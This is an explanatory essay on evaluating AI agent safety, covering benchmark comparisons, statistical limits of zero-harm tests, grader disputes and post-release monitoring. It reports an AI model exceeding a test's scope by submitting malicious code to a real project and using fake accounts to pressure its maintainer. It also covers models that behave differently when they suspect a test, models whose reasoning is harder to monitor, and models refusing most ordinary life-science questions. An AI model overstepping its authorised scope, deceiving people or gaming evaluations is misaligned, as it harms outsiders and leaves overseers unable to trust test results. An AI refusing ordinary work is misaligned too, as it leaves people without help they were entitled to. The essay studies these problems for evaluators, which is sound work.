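OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports a 2026 test on computer-use tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke misbehaviour. The announcement's results table apparently lists this test as an internal computer-use safety benchmark. The rate of unintended outcomes was 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 22.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Among Anthropic's models, it was 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 18.3% for Claude Fable 5.

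The improvement from 22.0% to 2.4% is large, but the announcement doesn't give the number of tasks, the grader or the share of these tasks that each model completed. Astra may have avoided some damage by stopping early, although its score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 shows that it is not simply inactive. If OpenAI chose tasks on which its older models had misbehaved, the gain over those models would also look bigger than it is.

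The models ran without the protections that OpenAI's products normally include. Adding one of these, an automatic reviewer that can refuse an agent's actions, lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 22.0% to 4.3% and Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. For Sol, the older model, adding the reviewer achieved most of the reduction that switching to Astra did. Results from the whole product, including its safeguards, therefore give customers a better estimate of how much damage to expect.

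### The July 2026 incident

In an AISI test of how well models could attack computer systems, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks. AISI said the models had not been told to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations.

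In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic still judged the conduct to be severe overreach and dishonesty. Neither a check of whether the agent had retrieved the data nor a measure of actual damage would have recorded this conduct.

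During the run, the model had described its targets as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the run from just before the malicious submission to test whether that belief explained the attack. The researchers gave the model a summary of its earlier work, as agents often receive in long tasks, and added evidence to it that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model then continued with simulated tools that could not reach anyone.

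Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. Yet once the summary contained about four of the edits, the model usually answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. An evaluator who only interviewed the model would therefore have had little warning of how it behaved. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

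Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model accepts poor arguments because they let it continue the task. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers keep such files too. They acknowledge their evidence for the cause is indirect, since they don't know the details of the model's training.

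They then ran eight models through 100 simulated security tests and graded how far each went towards attacking an outsider. Their scale has five stages. The first two, which include investigating the outsider, have no effect outside the test. The agent affects others from the third stage, creating a fake identity, to the fifth, trying to deliver malicious code. The scale doesn't measure how much damage a successful attack would do.

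Mythos 5 reached the last stage in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. OpenAI's tests also include three other models. One of these tests measured how often a model went beyond its authorised target in a difficult or impossible security task.

| Model | Unintended outcomes in computer use (OpenAI) | Went beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) |
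|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 0% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 48% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | not reported | 1% |

Astra looks much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests and much more dangerous in AISI's. A likely reason is that Astra often detected AISI's simulation. In 89% of those runs, its reasoning included a statement that the tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have attacked because it treated the outsider as fictional. The two tests also used different tasks. Whatever the reason, a buyer who saw only one of these tests would choose the model that looks more dangerous in the other.

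Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never reached the last stage. GPT-5.5's stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's were mostly the limits of the task or the harm to others. GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring, because the model might have gone further if the attack had been easier.

### No harm in 200 runs

Suppose the shop's evaluator writes 200 complaints containing hidden instructions to send the refund to a different account, and the agent obeys none of them. The true rate of obedience may still be above zero. If it is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful act in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

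*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

For 200 runs, that is about 1.5%.

| Runs without harm | Upper limit on the true rate | Harmful runs in 100,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | about 1,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The last column shows how much harm the test has not ruled out. It is not a forecast, because the true rate may be far below the limit. An agent that would harm about 1,500 customers over 100,000 requests would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect record in a test of 200 requests.

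The limit is higher if graders miss some harm. Each of the shop's graders missed two of ten planted disclosures. If a grader catches 80% of harmful runs and finds none in 200, the true rate could be as high as about 1.9% (1.5%/0.8). The limit also rises if the runs aren't independent. 200 attempts at the same ten complaints give little evidence of how the agent would handle an eleventh complaint with a different trick in it.

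Even a low attack success rate is dangerous because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 1.5% chance of success, someone who sends 100 hostile messages has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. In AgentHarm, GPT-4o with a jailbreak had an average harm score of 70.7%, which rose to 83.7% when only the highest-scoring of five attempts at each task was counted. For deliberate attacks, evaluators should therefore report the chance of success within a realistic number of attempts.

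For accidental harm, testing the situations in which harm is likely is more efficient than sampling requests at random. Suppose the shop corrects most of the disclosures, and the agent now mixes up customers only when two have the same name. If one request in 500 involves a shared name, a random sample of 200 requests has a 67% chance of containing no such request. If the evaluator writes 200 requests with shared names and finds 20 disclosures, the estimated rate is 10% for those requests and 0.02% overall (0.10 × 1/500). The overall estimate depends on knowing how common shared names are, and it misses disclosures with any other cause.

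Searching old logs can reveal rare harm because it can cover far more runs than a test could. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 logs of runs that might have had internet access. The fourth was in a group of logs that this search overlooked. A wider search then covered about 481 million logs. A filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

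The overall rate of one incident in 120 million runs is misleadingly low, because most of the 481 million runs probably gave the model no chance to reach an outside system. The rate among runs in which an incident was possible is closer to three in 141,000, or about one in 47,000, though this is a rough figure.

### Disputed harm and excessive caution

Graders who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether an act was harmful. For the guardrail test, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan had a model propose next steps partway through a task. When they asked the model for steps towards something unsafe, people judged 17 of the 105 proposals irrelevant but harmless. When they asked it only for something that fitted the situation, people judged 19 of 112 unsafe. Some of the mismatch arises because the first step of a dangerous plan can be harmless in itself, such as opening a settings menu, so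 a grader has to know whether to judge the step or the plan.

The evaluator can reduce such disputes by having graders answer the factual questions separately: what the agent changed or revealed, whose it was, and whether the agent had permission. Graders can usually answer these from records. They will still disagree about severity, so the evaluator can publish results for strict and lenient thresholds, as in the shop's 27.5%, 3.5% and 2.5%. Model graders need particular care, because experts agreed with only about 7% of the side effects that one older grader reported.

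Excessive caution is harder to notice, because a refusal causes no incident. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three life-science and medicinal-chemistry benchmarks because the models refused most of the questions. An evaluator who counted only dangerous answers on those benchmarks would have rated both models nearly perfect. Anthropic may consider these refusals justified, but a biologist who asks an ordinary question still gets no help.

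CuP penalises caution by giving no credit for unfinished tasks, and AgentHarm tests for it directly with harmless versions of its harmful tasks. For the refund agent, the evaluator could pair each hostile complaint with a similar but honest one, such as a message from a customer whose card has expired and who needs the refund sent to another account. An agent that refuses both avoids the attack but doesn't help the honest customer.

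### Agents that suspect a test

All these estimates rely on an agent behaving in a test as it would in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two suspicions that could change how it behaves. An agent that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it wouldn't do to real people, which would make the test overstate the danger. If it thinks someone is testing its conduct, it may behave unusually well, and the test would then understate the danger.

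In the 100 scenarios used by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 suggested that its conduct might be being tested in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Later Claude models attacked far less often and voiced this suspicion much more often. The researchers could not tell whether these better results reflected better values, better detection of tests, or both.

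Suppose an agent commits no harmful act in 200 runs but suspects it is being tested in 96% of them. If the suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, the upper limit on the true rate of harmful acts is 1.5%. If the agent behaves well only because of the suspicion, only the eight runs without it are informative, and the upper limit rises to 31%. These results don't show which limit applies.

Comparing runs with and without stated suspicion would help if there were enough of each, but models don't always write down what affects their behaviour. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs of a wider decline in monitorability, based on the institute's pre-release tests of models.

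One response is to make tests more realistic, which Järviniemi and colleagues are working on. Another is to keep checking the agent after release, when its actions have real consequences. The shop's staff could inspect a random sample of the letters actually sent and every complaint about privacy. OpenAI monitors Astra in use with programs that examine its reasoning and actions and can stop unauthorised activity.

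Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the agent had concluded that nothing was real, because some models have described their surroundings as a simulation in real use too. Mythos 5 did so in July while attacking a real maintainer.
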